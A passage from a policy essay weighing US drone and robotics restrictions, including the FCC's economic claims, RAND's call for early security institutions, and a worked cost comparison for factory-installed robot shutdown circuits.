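The FCC also claims an economic benefit in its proposal on military-grade drones, saying that American drone makers have raised billions of dollars and created thousands of manufacturing jobs since the first drone listing. This is weak evidence that the restrictions' economic benefits exceed their costs. Investors naturally put money into companies when the government has just shut out their foreign competitors, and the figures leave out farmers and surveyors who now pay more for drones or go without them.

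Competitiveness affects security as well as profits. Vermeer and colleagues worry that if Chinese companies dominate robotics, the United States will depend on machines that could spy on it or be used against it. Strict rules on domestic robots could make this more likely by slowing American manufacturers, as could expensive parts. Import restrictions protect those manufacturers at home but don't help them sell in Brazil or Indonesia, where buyers can still choose a cheaper Chinese robot. RAND's researchers want dedicated institutions to manage the trade-off between security and economic benefit.

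They argue for starting now because robot designs will be harder to change later. In many industrial systems, engineers added network connections to old equipment that was not designed to resist hackers, and securing it has been a struggle ever since. Robotics is still young enough to avoid this problem. Once millions of robots are in use, owners' habits and manufacturers' factories will depend on the existing designs.

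Suppose a separate shutdown circuit costs $20 if the factory installs it and $150 if a technician adds it later. For 10,000 robots, that is $200,000 now or $1.5 million later. On cost alone, installing the circuit now makes sense if the chance of needing it later is above 20/150, or about 13%. Counting the harm that robots without the circuit might do in the meantime would lower that threshold.

The calculation is much less favourable to a ban on dexterous humanoids in homes, which would cost far more than $20 per robot because owners would lose all the work the machines could have done. A ban based on today's designs could also become outdated.

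RAND's historical examples don't quite support its advice to act early. Vermeer and colleagues cite the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) as institutions that made flying safer and built public trust. But Congress created the FAA in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people, and the TSA in the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In both cases the government acted only after a disaster. This suggests that RAND's advice would be hard to follow, though the people on those aircraft would have been better off if the government had acted earlier.
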